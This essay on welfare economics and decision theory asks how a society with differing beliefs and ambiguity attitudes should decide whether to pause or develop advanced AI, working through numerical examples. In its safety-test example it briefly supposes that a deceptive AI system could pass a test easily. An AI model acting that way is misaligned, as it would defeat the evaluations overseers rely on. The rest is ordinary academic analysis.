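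Li gives an example in which two people each have a dollar and bet it on an event. One thinks the event's probability is two thirds, and the other thinks it is one third. Suppose both are slightly averse to risk but still want to bet. The no-betting criterion doesn't support the bet, because no single probability could make both want it. The bet is also inefficient under the belief-neutral criterion, because whatever the true probability *p* is, both would do better by dividing the two dollars in advance, with 2*p* for the first person and 2(1 − *p*) for the second. Keeping one dollar each is efficient under every probability.

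The belief-neutral criterion often leaves acts unranked because a comparison must hold for every distribution in the hull. Danan and colleagues treat the criterion as essentially a special case of their theorem, the case where each individual has a single probability distribution and society keeps every distribution in the hull.

### Overriding what everyone wants

Critics can object that these rules let society override preferences that everyone holds. Suppose the first group puts *p* at exactly 5% and values the status quo at 0.96, while the second puts *p* at exactly 60% and values the status quo at 0.41. Developing is worth 0.95 to the first group and 0.40 to the second, so everyone prefers to pause. If society averages their probabilities equally but gives the second group 80% of the weight on tastes, it values developing at 0.675 and the status quo at 0.52, so it develops anyway.

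One could defend society's decision by saying that the groups want to pause for different reasons. If the second group accepted the first group's estimate, it would strongly prefer to develop, so the groups might no longer agree after a discussion. This defence seems less persuasive here than in the duel, where the two gentlemen can't both be right about winning. The first group could be right about the risk and still have good reason to pause, because it values the status quo so highly.

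Society can avoid this particular conflict by using the same weights for beliefs and tastes. If each person's value for pausing is higher than their value for developing, the weighted average for pausing must be higher too. But a government may have good reasons to use different weights. For example, it might give more weight to the probabilities of people with a good forecasting record while counting everyone's interests equally. It would then sometimes override a unanimous preference about whether to develop.

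The research centres are a harder case. If society averages Ann's 30% and Bob's 60%, it gives the treaty a 45% chance of coming into force, so it would rather build Ann's centre if that happens than hold a lottery with a known 40% chance of building it. Ann prefers the lottery. Qu defends as benevolent paternalism a criterion that would stop some trades between people with different beliefs. Overruling Ann could be defended in the same way if Bob knows something she doesn't. But if he has simply guessed differently, it is hard to see why his guess should count against her in a matter that affects only her.

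### How cautious should society be?

Critics can also object that these rules don't settle how much society should dislike ambiguity. Danan and colleagues extend their theorem to people who have maxmin, smooth or variational preferences by using only part of each person's ranking. They keep a person's preference for *f* over *g* only if it would survive mixing both acts with any third act in the same proportions. The remaining ranking is a Bewley preference, so the theorem applies to it. But this step discards people's attitudes to ambiguity, and the theorem doesn't restrict society's attitude.

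Society still needs a complete ranking to be sure of reaching a decision. Danan and colleagues show that any transitive ranking that completes a Bewley preference and satisfies a mild continuity condition has the form

*V*(*f*) = α(*f*) min{E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)] : *P* in *C*} + (1 − α(*f*)) max{E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)] : *P* in *C*}.

This is the Hurwicz variant of maxmin, except that α, the weight on the worst case, may differ from act to act. Maxmin sets α to 1 for every act, and an expected-utility maximiser varies it so that each act gets its value under one fixed distribution. Not every choice of α is acceptable. Suppose society's hull of catastrophe probabilities runs from 1% to 60%. Developing AI with a reliable off switch is worth between 0.82 and 0.997, and developing it without one is worth between 0.40 and 0.99. The switch makes developing better at every probability in the hull. But if society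 used α = 1 for developing with the switch and α = 0 for developing without it, it would value the first at 0.82 and the second at 0.99, and so choose the worse option.

Society may override a unanimous preference even when it isn't spurious. Suppose everyone has the same tastes, considers any *p* from 5% to 50% plausible and uses maxmin. They value developing at 0.5, so they all prefer a lottery with a known 60% chance of abundance and a 40% chance of catastrophe. They have no disagreements about tastes or beliefs that could cancel out. A society with the same tastes and prior set but with α = 0 for every act values developing at 0.95 and rejects the lottery. Danan and colleagues' theorem permits this because the lottery is worse than developing if *p* is 5%, so the ranking that the theorem uses doesn't include the preference.

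Kurata and Nakamura's condition doesn't determine α either. A society that ranks every pair of acts usually can't satisfy it directly, because if nobody can rank *f* and *g*, society would have to strictly prefer each to the other. Society can instead apply the condition to the underlying Bewley preference, but that still leaves α open. Alon and Gayer determine α, but only by assuming that society uses maxmin.

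To answer this objection, society can respect people's complete rankings wherever their tastes agree. It then has to choose the lottery in the example with the known 60% chance. If it averages the two groups' maxmin valuations equally, it values developing at 0.675, whereas the weaker principle allows any value from 0.40 to 0.99. Society's caution then comes from its members, though it still has to choose the weights. However, Mudekereza cites a 1967 argument by the economist Peter Diamond that individuals and society needn't use the same decision rule. A government might reasonably be more cautious than its citizens when it takes risks on behalf of people who can't be consulted.

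## What if society respects every unanimous preference and gives up statewise dominance?

All the rules in the previous section let society override a unanimous preference. Society can avoid this by adding up what each act is worth to each person, given that person's own beliefs and dislike of ambiguity. If everyone values one act more than another, its total is higher, so society never goes against a unanimous preference. But society sometimes has to choose an act whose outcome it considers worse in every state than another available act's.

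### Adding up people's own valuations

Ada and Ben's policy *g* pauses AI development if event *E* happens and otherwise takes a known 50-50 gamble between abundance and catastrophe. Both use maxmin, with a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for the probability of *E*, and prefer the lottery with known odds. (Numbers in this section are illustrative unless a source is named.)

| | Ada's valuation | Ben's valuation | Equally weighted sum | Society's utility in each state |
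|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy *g* | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| Lottery | 0.585 | 0.315 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

A society that ranks options by the sum chooses the lottery, although *g* would give it more whether or not *E* happens. If Ada and Ben have the smooth preferences from the earlier example, the sum is 0.464 for *g* and 0.475 for the lottery in that example, so society again chooses the lottery.

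Gajdos and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the sum is the only way to respect unanimity. Their impossibility theorem required society to obey the weak sure-thing principle, under which changing what happens without *E* can't reverse a preference about what happens with it. Their Proposition 4 drops this requirement for society but keeps it for individuals. Society must still rank all acts completely, consistently and without sudden jumps, and its ranking of two acts must stay the same if both are mixed with the same regular act. If the diversity condition also holds, society satisfies the Pareto principle if and only if

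*V*₀ = λ₁*V*₁ + … + λₙ*V*ₙ + μ

for every act that gives one common regular act if *E* happens and another if it doesn't. No weight λ is negative, and at least one is positive.

The formula is the same as in the impossibility theorem, but people no longer have to be neutral towards uncertainty about *E*. Society can therefore give weight to Ada, to Ben, and to a third person who enjoys ambiguity. Like Harsanyi's theorem, the result doesn't determine what the weights should be.

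### Choices that depend on what would have happened otherwise

Without the weak sure-thing principle, society may have no definite preference about what to do if *E* happens. The table shows the value the sum assigns to each of the two possible responses to *E*.

| What society does if *E* doesn't happen | Pause if *E* happens | Gamble if *E* happens |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| Pause | 0.5 | 0.41 |

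Society prefers to make the same choice, gambling or pausing, whether or not *E* happens, which keeps Ada's and Ben's fortunes from depending on *E*. So it can't decide whether to pause if *E* happens until it has settled what it would do if *E* didn't happen, even though *E* will already have happened when it acts on that decision.

Gajdos and colleagues point out that society could still have a partial ranking for the case in which *E* happens. It would prefer one act to another in that case only if it had the same preference whatever it planned to do if *E* didn't happen. This leaves pausing and gambling unranked. Society also can't use dominance to rule out bad options, so it meets a lower standard of rationality than Ada and Ben, who both satisfy statewise dominance.

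Society would give up at most 9 percentage points of a known chance of abundance to get rid of *g*, since *g* totals 0.41 and gives society 0.5 in each state. This limit would be lower with narrower probability ranges or more similar tastes.

### Changing course when the news arrives

Conditional preferences matter most when a government decides in stages. In the earlier example without lotteries, one policy imposes a long moratorium on advanced AI if a treaty comes into force and otherwise allows a supervised release. The alternative is a short moratorium followed by a slow release. Ada and Ben value these policies the same as *g* and the lottery, so both prefer the short moratorium.

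Suppose the government adopts the short moratorium in January and learns in March whether the treaty will come into force. If it will, the long moratorium is worth 0.5 to society and the short one 0.45, so the government switches to the long one, over Ben's objections. If the treaty fails, the supervised release is worth 0.5, so the government switches to that, over Ada's objections. The government could have predicted in January that it would abandon its policy in March whatever happened to the treaty.

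These changes can leave everyone worse off. Suppose the conditional policy was already in place, and each switch lowers the value of the outcome by 0.02 for both Ada and Ben. In January both still want to leave it, because the short moratorium is then worth 0.565 to Ada and 0.295 to Ben. In March the government switches back, and each loses another 0.02. They end up with the original policy, but each is 0.04 worse off than if the government had never switched.

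If the government foresees this, it may prefer not to know about the treaty. Waiting until March means following the conditional policy, which totals 0.41 in January, while committing to the short moratorium now totals 0.45. So the government would commit now even if the delay itself did no harm. If the choice depended on a safety test instead of a treaty, it would want to commit before seeing the result. That is a serious drawback for AI policy, since the usual reason for proceeding in stages is to learn from such tests.

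One can reply that the information isn't free. Nobody can insure a house after learning whether it will burn down, and Ada and Ben can't insure each other against the treaty's outcome once they know it. The short moratorium was their insurance, and it works only if the government keeps to it.

### Counting only the lowest valuation

Gajdos and colleagues mention a second rule that respects unanimous strict preferences, which is to value each act at the lowest of the individual valuations:

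*V*₀(*f*) = min{*V*₁(*f*), …, *V*ₙ(*f*)}.

If everyone prefers one act to another, the lowest valuation of the preferred act must be higher than the lowest valuation of the other. Under this rule *g* is worth 0.26 and the lottery 0.315, so society again chooses the lottery. Gajdos and colleagues say it isn't clear which principles the rule satisfies, apart from giving a complete, consistent and continuous ranking.

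In this example, the rule makes Ben a dictator, even though it sounds protective. Both people value catastrophe at 0 and abundance at 1, and Ben values the status quo less than Ada does, so no act is worth more to him than to her. Society therefore copies Ben, who is keener to develop AI. Each person's utility can also be measured as a gain or loss from the status quo, by subtracting 0.8 from Ada's valuations and 0.2 from Ben's. This changes neither person's preferences, but Ada's valuation is then never higher than Ben's, so society copies her instead. The weighted sum gives the same ranking on either scale. Using the minimum requires knowing who is worse off, which can't be determined from Ada's and Ben's preferences.

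The minimum rule also violates strict Pareto, because society's valuation doesn't change when an option improves only for people other than the one with the lowest valuation. It also departs from expected utility even when the probabilities are known. Suppose one outcome is worth 1 to Ann and 0 to Bob, and another is worth 0 to Ann and 1 to Bob. Each outcome scores 0, but a fair coin toss between them scores 0.5. Harsanyi's society would be indifferent between all three if it gave Ann and Bob equal weight.

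### Fairness before the event

Some economists think society *should* prefer the coin toss. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, raised this objection to Harsanyi with an example about a prize that only one person can have. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, presents it with Ann, Bob and a fair coin. The table adds two other prospects from Fleurbaey's paper.

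| Prospect | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Ann the prize | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Toss for the prize | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Equal shares | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Shared gamble | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The total is 4 whether Ann gets the prize or the coin decides, so the first two prospects are equally good according to an equally weighted sum. Diamond thinks the toss is better because it gives Bob a fair chance. A society can agree with him by preferring more equal expected utilities, an approach that Epstein and Segal also defended in 1992. But then it violates statewise dominance, because however the coin lands, one person has 4 and the other has 0, which an impartial society considers as good as Ann having 4 and Bob having 0.

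Diamond's objection is the best-known reason for thinking that dominance can be the wrong requirement for a society, but it supports the sum only in part. Both treat people's prospects as important in themselves, but the sum ranks the coin toss equal to giving one person the prize outright, as Harsanyi did. Ada and Ben also dislike *g* because they don't know the odds, not because it treats one of them unfairly. One can therefore agree with Diamond about the prize and still think society should choose *g*.

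### The case for judging outcomes

Fleurbaey replies with an example about climate change. In one scenario, regions near the poles gain and those near the equator suffer, and in the other the reverse happens. Either way, well-being is distributed much more unequally than it would be without climate change. But if nobody's expected utility falls, a society that looks only at expected utilities must call the change harmless, even though it knows it will consider the result a disaster.

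He also argues for dominance itself. If an adviser ranked outcomes exactly as society does and knew which state was the true one, society should surely take her advice. When one act is better in every state, society can work out what she would recommend without asking her. Ada and Ben's society knows that she would recommend *g*.

A defender of the sum can answer that nobody in this society has the adviser's preferences. An adviser who shared Ada's tastes would recommend *g* if *E* happens and the lottery if it doesn't, and one who shared Ben's would recommend the opposite. Only the average of their utilities favours *g* in both states, and society may have no reason to follow an average against the preference of every person in it. The dispute is partly about whether society's ranking of outcomes has any authority of its own or only summarises what people want.

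Fleurbaey keeps dominance and weakens the Pareto principle. Under his conditions, unanimous preferences about risky prospects bind society when everyone is equally well off in every state, and unanimous preferences about riskless ones always do. He shows that society must then maximise the expected value of an "equally distributed equivalent", the level of utility that would be just as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. One version is

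φ⁻¹((φ(*u*₁) + … + φ(*u*ₙ))/*n*),

where a concave φ expresses aversion to inequality. If φ is the square root, a distribution of 4 and 0 is as good as 1 each. The toss for the prize is then worth 1, while equal shares and the shared gamble are both worth 2.

Ann and Bob have the same expected utility in all three cases. Fleurbaey argues that society should still follow their indifference between equal shares and the shared gamble but not between equal shares and the toss, because society already knows that the toss will leave one winner and one loser. The future loser would prefer equal shares if they knew they were going to lose. Society knows no more than Ann and Bob do about how the shared gamble will turn out.

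Human extinction is closer to the shared gamble. Some people think society should be especially cautious about a risk that everyone shares, because bad luck would be a catastrophe for all. Fleurbaey suspects that this intuition comes from concern for later generations, whom he already includes in the population. His condition therefore gives no extra weight to a catastrophe just because it would affect everyone.

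His model assumes that society has one probability for each state, so it doesn't describe ambiguity, but we can still apply the formula to Ada and Ben. With the square root, the pause is worth 0.45 to society, the gamble 0.5 and the lottery about 0.43. Society chooses *g* whatever the probability of *E*.

He can also accommodate Diamond's intuition by including fairness in the description of an outcome. Losing after a fair toss is then a better outcome than losing without one, so a society that prefers the toss no longer violates dominance. Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015), in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, develop this idea by letting the value of an outcome depend on what might have happened instead. The same approach could justify choosing the lottery over *g* if living with unknown odds distressed Ada and Ben enough to lower society's utility from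 *g* by more than 0.05 in at least one state. But a maxmin person may choose cautiously without being distressed. And if any feature of the whole act can count as part of an outcome, dominance rules out far fewer preferences.

Mongin and Pivato list compromises between ex ante and ex post criteria as a third option. Suppose society takes a weighted average of each act's ex ante and ex post values. With equal weights, *g* is worth 0.455, above the lottery's 0.45, so society overrides Ada and Ben's shared preference for the lottery. With 60% of the weight on the ex ante value, *g* is worth only 0.446, so society prefers the lottery and violates dominance. Fleurbaey objects that such mixtures combine the drawbacks of both approaches.

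### Who is responsible for a person's beliefs?

The ex ante sum can also handle people with different probabilities. In the case of the two research centres, a society that needed one probability for the treaty couldn't satisfy both Ann and Bob. The sum uses Ann's probability for Ann's centre and Bob's for Bob's, so each gets the choice they want. None of the ex post rules does this, which is a strong point in the sum's favour.

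But the sum also relies on people's beliefs when they are mistaken. Each half of the country wants a different effect from the public AI laboratory and is 80% confident of getting it, so the sum is higher with the laboratory than without it, even though society would prefer not to have it in either state.

*Social decision under uncertainty and responsibility for beliefs* (Hayashi and Lombardi, 2016) asks how far people should be responsible for their own beliefs. A later version, *Fair social decision under uncertainty and belief disagreements* (Hayashi and Lombardi, 2019), assumes that individuals maximise expected utility. Society may choose a set of beliefs for each person, use maxmin with that set on the person's behalf, and then combine the results. If society respects every unanimous preference, each set can contain only the person's own probability.

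A weaker principle binds society only if everyone would be better off according to every member's beliefs. Society may then judge each person's prospects by any set of probabilities within the range of the group's opinions, rather than by that person's own beliefs. If it uses the full range from 20% to 80% for both halves, the laboratory is worth only 0.2 to each, compared with 0.6 without it, so society rejects the laboratory.

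This objection has less force against Ada and Ben, because they share one prior set and neither thinks the other's forecasts are wrong. If their dislike of ambiguity is a taste, like Ada's attachment to the status quo, society has as much reason to count it as it has to count any other taste. If it is a poor way of handling evidence, society could correct it as it might correct overconfidence. Whether society should follow the sum and choose the lottery depends largely on which of these is true.

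### Agreement that everyone knows about

The Pareto principle still conflicts with dominance if society ignores agreements that depend on private information and respects only those that would remain after everyone learned what the others wanted. Chambers and Hayashi (2014) show this in *Preference Aggregation With Incomplete Information*, where they apply the Pareto principle only when it is common knowledge that everyone prefers an act, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Together with dominance, even this restricted principle implies that people have a common prior within the smallest event that is common knowledge. Society must then add up expected utilities using that prior, both ex ante and ex post.

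According to Hayashi and Lombardi, Chambers and Hayashi trace the impossibility to the fact that, when beliefs differ, how much each person counts depends on the state. The same problem arises in the choice between a moratorium and a release.

Zuber cites the theorem to show that a society that keeps dominance generally can't follow the minimum rule, which sides with whoever is worst off, and still respect unanimity. Anyone who keeps dominance must therefore disregard some agreements that are common knowledge. Ada and Ben's preference for the lottery could easily be one of them, since they have read the same evidence and have nothing left to tell each other.

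### Keeping to a plan

Critics have long argued that ex ante fairness is inconsistent over time. Suppose society tosses a coin for the prize and Ann wins. Society can give her the prize or toss again, and another toss would restore equal expected utilities. If society preferred to toss the first time, it should prefer to toss again, and nobody would ever get the prize.

Fleurbaey reports Epstein and Segal's reply that society should compute expected utilities only at the relevant time and let later decisions depend on what has already happened. Bob had his fair chance, so there is no need for another toss. By the same reasoning, the government should keep to the short moratorium in March because Ada and Ben agreed to it when neither knew which of them it would favour. A law that is hard to repeal could help, and both would vote for it in January.

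This solves the problem if everyone can agree on the relevant time, but AI policy has no obvious starting point, unlike a prize draw. People born after January never agreed to the moratorium, and in March the government may get news that nobody had thought of in January. It therefore needs some way to tell when the old agreement no longer applies. Fleurbaey and colleagues accept that time consistency can be repaired but consider the violation of dominance more serious. Even a government that never breaks its promises may be carrying out a plan that it considers worse than an alternative in every state.

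Fleurbaey's own rule has a similar problem, because the well-being of people who bear no risk can affect which risks others may take. Suppose Ann can have 2 for certain or an even chance of 4.2 or 0.2, and Bob has 2 either way. Under the square-root version of the rule, the gamble is worth about 1.93 to society, so society rejects it. If Bob has died and society no longer counts him, the gamble is worth 2.2 and society accepts it, even though Ann's options are the same.

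Society can avoid the reversal by continuing to count the dead, but then a decision about AI might depend on how well off people were in the Middle Ages. Another ex post rule adds up φ(*u*) for everyone and maximises the expected total. Bob contributes the same amount whatever Ann does, so his death doesn't change society's choice. But Fleurbaey objects that this rule overrides unanimous preferences even when there is no inequality. If Ann and Bob faced the gamble together and always got the same result, both would want to take it, but society would still refuse.

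Society can also give up its aversion to inequality and use a weighted sum of utilities in each state. Bob's utility then has no effect on the comparison. Fleurbaey proves that society must do this if it keeps dominance and respects unanimous preferences among any group whose members share a risk equally while nobody else faces any risk.

That is the best reply for the ex post society that chose *g*, since it values outcomes by a plain average of Ada's and Ben's utilities and so will never switch policies merely because someone has died. If the society itself uses maxmin, it may still change its plans when it learns something new, as any ambiguity-averse person may.

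## Must society itself maximise expected utility?

Society can avoid changing its plans in this way if it assigns one probability to each state and maximises expected utility, as Harsanyi assumed. It then keeps his weighted sum of utilities and never chooses an act whose outcome it considers worse in every state, but it has to overrule members who dislike ambiguity.

A society that maximises expected utility sometimes has to overrule its citizens even when they agree about everything. Suppose every citizen is like Carol, who values the status quo at 0.85, takes both 2% and 20% seriously as estimates of *p*, the probability that control fails, and uses maxmin. (These numbers, and the others in this section without a named source, are illustrations.) They all want to pause, but a society with the same tastes that uses the average estimate, 11%, goes ahead. The citizens have no differences in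 taste or belief, so nobody can dismiss their agreement as spurious. The only ground left for overruling them is that they are wrong to dislike ambiguity.

### Plans that people later abandon

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that ambiguity aversion is not rational. One test of rationality is whether a person would stand by her choice after someone had explained the decision to her. Ellsberg's choices seem to pass, since some decision theorists stuck to them on reflection. But Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, a draft of the same paper, object that these theorists have only thought about single choices. They think the same theorists would be embarrassed to see what their preferences imply over a sequence of choices.

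One of their examples uses an urn of 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportions. You first decide whether to pay for a ticket that wins a prize if the ball drawn is yellow. You then learn whether it is yellow, and if it isn't, you bet on black or red for the same prize. Someone with Ellsberg's preferences who hasn't bought the ticket plans to bet on black, which has a known one-in-three chance. Someone who has bought it plans to bet on red, because "red or yellow" has a known two-in-three chance. If both keep to their plans, they bet differently on the same ball with the same information, only because one of them paid for a ticket that is now worthless, a sunk cost that economists teach their students to ignore.

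A maxmin person could instead ignore the plan and consider only the balls that are still possible. She then bets on black whether or not she bought the ticket, because the chance of black is now at least one in three and the chance of red could be zero. But if she bought the ticket, she had planned to bet on red. If she foresees that she will abandon this plan, she would rather bet before she learns whether the ball is yellow. For a prize worth 10, betting on red before learning this is worth 6.67 to her in advance, whereas learning first and then betting on black is worth 3.33.

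A safety test can have the same effect. Suppose Carol knows that a new AI design has a 10% chance of escaping control. Developing it is worth 0.90 to her and pausing is worth 0.85, so she wants to develop it. Someone then offers her a free test that half of such designs pass. Nobody knows whether passing is a good sign or a bad one, perhaps because a deceptive system would find the test easy. After either result, the chance of losing control could be anything from 0% to 20%, so developing is worth 0.80 in the worst case. Carol therefore pauses whether the design passes or fails. Because she can predict this, she would give up as much as 0.05 to avoid the test. An expected-utility maximiser would never do so, since she could ignore the result.

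Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explain why sensible people might make Ellsberg's choices by mistake. In ordinary life, the person who offers you a bet often controls the odds, so it is wise to avoid bets you can't check. People may carry this habit into laboratories where nobody has rigged the urn. The habit may suit AI policy better than the laboratory, because companies that profit from developing AI supply much of the evidence about its safety. But distrust of a company's figures is a reason to use a higher probability of catastrophe, and an expected-utility maximiser can do that too.

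### Three ways to stay coherent

In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi accepts that ambiguity-averse people behave in these ways but denies that this makes them irrational. He traces the examples to two properties of expected utility, consequentialism and dynamic consistency. Consequentialism means that a person's preferences at any point depend only on what can still happen. Dynamic consistency means that she still wants to carry out the plan she made at the start. Having both is equivalent to obeying Savage's sure-thing principle and updating in the usual way. The ambiguity-averse choices in Ellsberg's examples violate that principle, so anyone who makes them must give up at least part of one property.

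Economists can keep any two of consequentialism, dynamic consistency, and the freedom to represent every attitude to ambiguity. Here is how each option applies to Carol and the safety test.

| What Carol gives up | What she does |
|---|---|
| Dynamic consistency | Predicts that she would pause after the test, so she refuses it and develops |
| Consequentialism | Takes the test and develops whatever it shows, because that was her plan |
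| Some attitudes to ambiguity | Allows from the start that the risk might be 20% after either result, so she pauses with or without the test |

Siniscalchi prefers the approach in the first row, which he calls consistent planning. He denies that such a person dislikes information itself. If Carol could bind herself in advance to develop, she would lose nothing by taking the test, so she is paying for the ability to commit. The third approach is the most popular in applications, but it also has a drawback here, because Carol has to set aside her knowledge that the overall risk is 10%.

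He and his opponents agree that it is irrational to make plans without foreseeing that you will abandon them, since you may end up with an option that is worse in every state. He thinks rationality requires little beyond avoiding such options and ranking acts consistently, and that his opponents are mostly reporting which trade-offs they personally dislike. In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agrees with the critics that the literature hasn't shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational. But he argues that people should aim for robust choices instead of avoiding ambiguity, and that robust choices can legitimately depend on context and so violate the usual consistency conditions.

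Siniscalchi's reply works better for Carol than for her government. She can decide which trade-off to accept and stick to it, but a government can rarely bind its successors. It also has to justify its decisions, and ministers who refused a free safety test because they knew how they would react to the result would struggle to do so publicly. This is a good reason for a society to tolerate ambiguity aversion less in its own decisions than in its members' private ones.

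### Can a government justify its number?

The need to justify decisions publicly also creates a problem for expected utility. *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2009) describes a health official who must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborns. The vaccine prevents deaths from one virus but can itself kill, and nobody knows either probability. Some babies will probably die whatever she decides, and she will have to face their parents. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler conclude that it would be irrational for her to pick probabilities arbitrarily and act on them.

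Savage's axioms don't help the official choose, because they only require her beliefs to be consistent with each other. Someone who starts out certain that smoking is harmless, and so never changes her mind, violates none of them. Gilboa and colleagues therefore treat rationality as having several parts that can conflict, including internal coherence and a basis in evidence. An official without evidence can follow a default, such as leaving the vaccine out, or plan for the worst case. A default favours the status quo, and worst-case planning violates the sure-thing principle, so neither is perfectly rational. But Gilboa and colleagues don't think acting on an invented probability is perfectly rational either.

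A society that has to decide about AI is in a similar position. If its members value the status quo at 0.85, it develops AI when it puts *p* at 11% and pauses when it puts *p* at 16%. Both figures lie within the range that everyone takes seriously, and the axioms don't determine which to use. Gilboa and his co-authors also find Savage's axioms less compelling when an analyst has had to construct the states. AI catastrophe fits that description well, since nobody has a full list of the ways it could happen.

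However, a prior set needs justification as well. Carol pauses because her highest estimate is 20%, and she would develop if it were 14%. If nobody can defend 11% over 16% as a single estimate, it may be just as hard to defend 20% over 14% as the top of the range. Maxmin then replaces one arbitrary number with another, unless the evidence rules out extreme probabilities more clearly than it singles out one in the middle.

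*Objective and Subjective Rationality* offers a way to be open about this. It derives two rankings from one set of priors, treating Bewley's ranking as objectively rational and the maxmin ranking as subjectively rational. Carol's government could then say that developing with a reliable off switch is objectively better than developing without one, but that its choice to pause also depends on caution.

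### Harsanyi's case against maximin

The philosopher John Rawls had already defended worst-case reasoning in *A Theory of Justice*. He asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know who they would be in it. He thought that in this "original position" they would use maximin, picking the option with the best worst outcome. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) objected that maximin would lead to absurd decisions and held that people in the original position should maximise expected utility instead.

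Maximin ignores how likely each outcome is, so anyone who followed it would have to refuse an operation on a painful knee, since patients sometimes die under anaesthetic. Harsanyi also complained that Rawls's theory would force us to discriminate against the legitimate needs of people who are fortunate, for example in their health or artistic talent. That complaint is about giving priority to the worst-off person, not to the worst state.

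Maxmin expected utility differs from maximin. Under maxmin, a patient who thinks her chance of dying in a knee operation is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 5,000 can still choose to have it if her knee hurts enough. The two rules coincide only if her prior set includes distributions that make each act's worst outcome certain. Harsanyi's objection therefore has little force against Carol, who never puts *p* above 20%, but much more against a society that takes seriously every answer to AI Impacts' 2023 survey, since those ran up to 100%.

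Harsanyi's original position doesn't supply a probability of catastrophe either. In it, people assume they are equally likely to turn out to be anyone. In *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, Moehler (2018) argues that this assumption expresses a moral ideal of impersonality, while Rawls's refusal to use probabilities expresses ideals of autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, so neither man has simply made an error in decision theory. No observation could count against the equal chances, because they are a way of treating people alike. But whether people will lose control of AI is a question about the world, and someone can accept Harsanyi's moral ideal while having no idea what *p* is.

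### Utilitarian aggregation without expected utility

Zuber's theorem suggests that anyone who wants to add up utilities is committed to expected utility. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas make the opposite claim, and Gertler (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, shared their summary of the argument online. They begin with a single standard for ranking prospects, where a prospect is one person's chances of ending up at each level of welfare. The standard applies to everybody. It need not satisfy any of the axioms of expected utility, and it may leave some prospects unranked. Three axioms connect it to society's ranking:

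- Anteriority: If every person faces the same prospect under two policies, the policies are equally good.
- Reduction to Prospects: If two policies each guarantee that everyone ends up equally well off, society ranks them as the standard ranks the prospects they give each person.
- Two-Stage Anonymity: If a device with known odds decides between two policies, swapping people's places in one of them makes no difference.

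A two-person case shows how the axioms work together. Suppose a policy gives Ann one prospect and Bob another. By Two-Stage Anonymity, it is just as good to toss a fair coin and swap their places if it lands tails. Ann and Bob then each have a half chance of either prospect. By Anteriority, the policy is still just as good if we also ensure that they always end up equally well off. By Reduction to Prospects, society then ranks the policy as the standard ranks that half-and-half prospect.

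For *n* people, if *Lᵢ* and *Mᵢ* are the prospects that policies *L* and *M* give person *i*, then society ranks *L* at least as high as *M* if and only if the standard ranks

(*L*₁ + … + *L*ₙ)/*n* at least as high as (*M*₁ + … + *M*ₙ)/*n*.

Society compares two options by comparing the prospects each gives someone who is equally likely to be anyone. This is Harsanyi's original position without his assumption about how the person in it should treat risk. If the standard for comparing these prospects satisfies a strong form of independence, society maximises expected total utility, as in Harsanyi's theorem. But the standard could be maximin, in which case society follows Rawls. The axioms exclude both Diamond's concern for equal chances and Fleurbaey's concern for avoiding unequal results.

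The theorem avoids the impossibility because it leaves out differences in taste. Ada and Ben's conflict arose because they valued the status quo differently, whereas here society values everyone's prospects by one standard. If an AI policy gives everyone the same fate, society applies the standard to that fate, and it chooses to pause if the standard is Carol's preferences.

That is a serious drawback for anyone who wants society to respect people's own attitudes to AI risk. The theorem doesn't determine whether the standard should be Carol's caution, a bolder person's neutrality, or something else, so somebody has to decide. Once society has a standard, a citizen who disagrees with it has no influence even on how society evaluates her own prospects. If the standard values the status quo at 0.5, for instance, society chooses *g* although Ada and Ben both prefer the lottery.

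Society may overrule a unanimous preference even if everyone accepts the standard. Suppose everyone uses maxmin and thinks the probability of an AI treaty is between 0.2 and 0.8. One policy builds a research centre in Ann's region if the treaty comes into force and in Bob's if it doesn't. Another gives each region a known 30% chance of a centre. The first policy is worth 0.2 to each of them and the second 0.3, so both prefer the second. But someone with an equal chance of being Ann or Bob would have a 50% chance of getting a centre under the first policy, whatever the probability of the treaty. Society therefore chooses the first. McCarthy and his co-authors acknowledge the general point that adding the Pareto principle to their axioms is essentially equivalent to adding strong independence. An ambiguity-averse standard violates independence, so they keep ambiguity aversion by giving up the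 Pareto principle.

Extinction also affects who will ever exist. In the version of the theorem for changing populations, a social ranking exists only if adding the same chance of never existing to two prospects can't change how the standard ranks them. Maxmin meets this condition. Carol's variational preferences made her switch from pausing to developing when every option carried an extra 90% risk of catastrophe. If we replace that catastrophe with never existing, her preferences would violate the condition.

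### Worst cases in regulation

Governments already make decisions without reliable probabilities. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, considers what regulators should do when they can list the possible outcomes but not say how likely they are, and suggests that AI may be such a case. Sometimes regulators can decide without probabilities. For example, they should adopt a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million if its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. Sunstein calls this breakeven analysis. It works like a Bewley preference because adopting the rule is better under every distribution. It fails if both the benefits and the harms of a technology could be anything from zero to enormous, with extinction among the possible harms.

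Regulators could then treat every possibility as equally likely, but Sunstein considers this arbitrary because they have no reason to believe it. They can reject that approach without adopting maximin, since *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists two other established rules for deciding without probabilities, Savage's minimax regret and the Hurwicz criterion.

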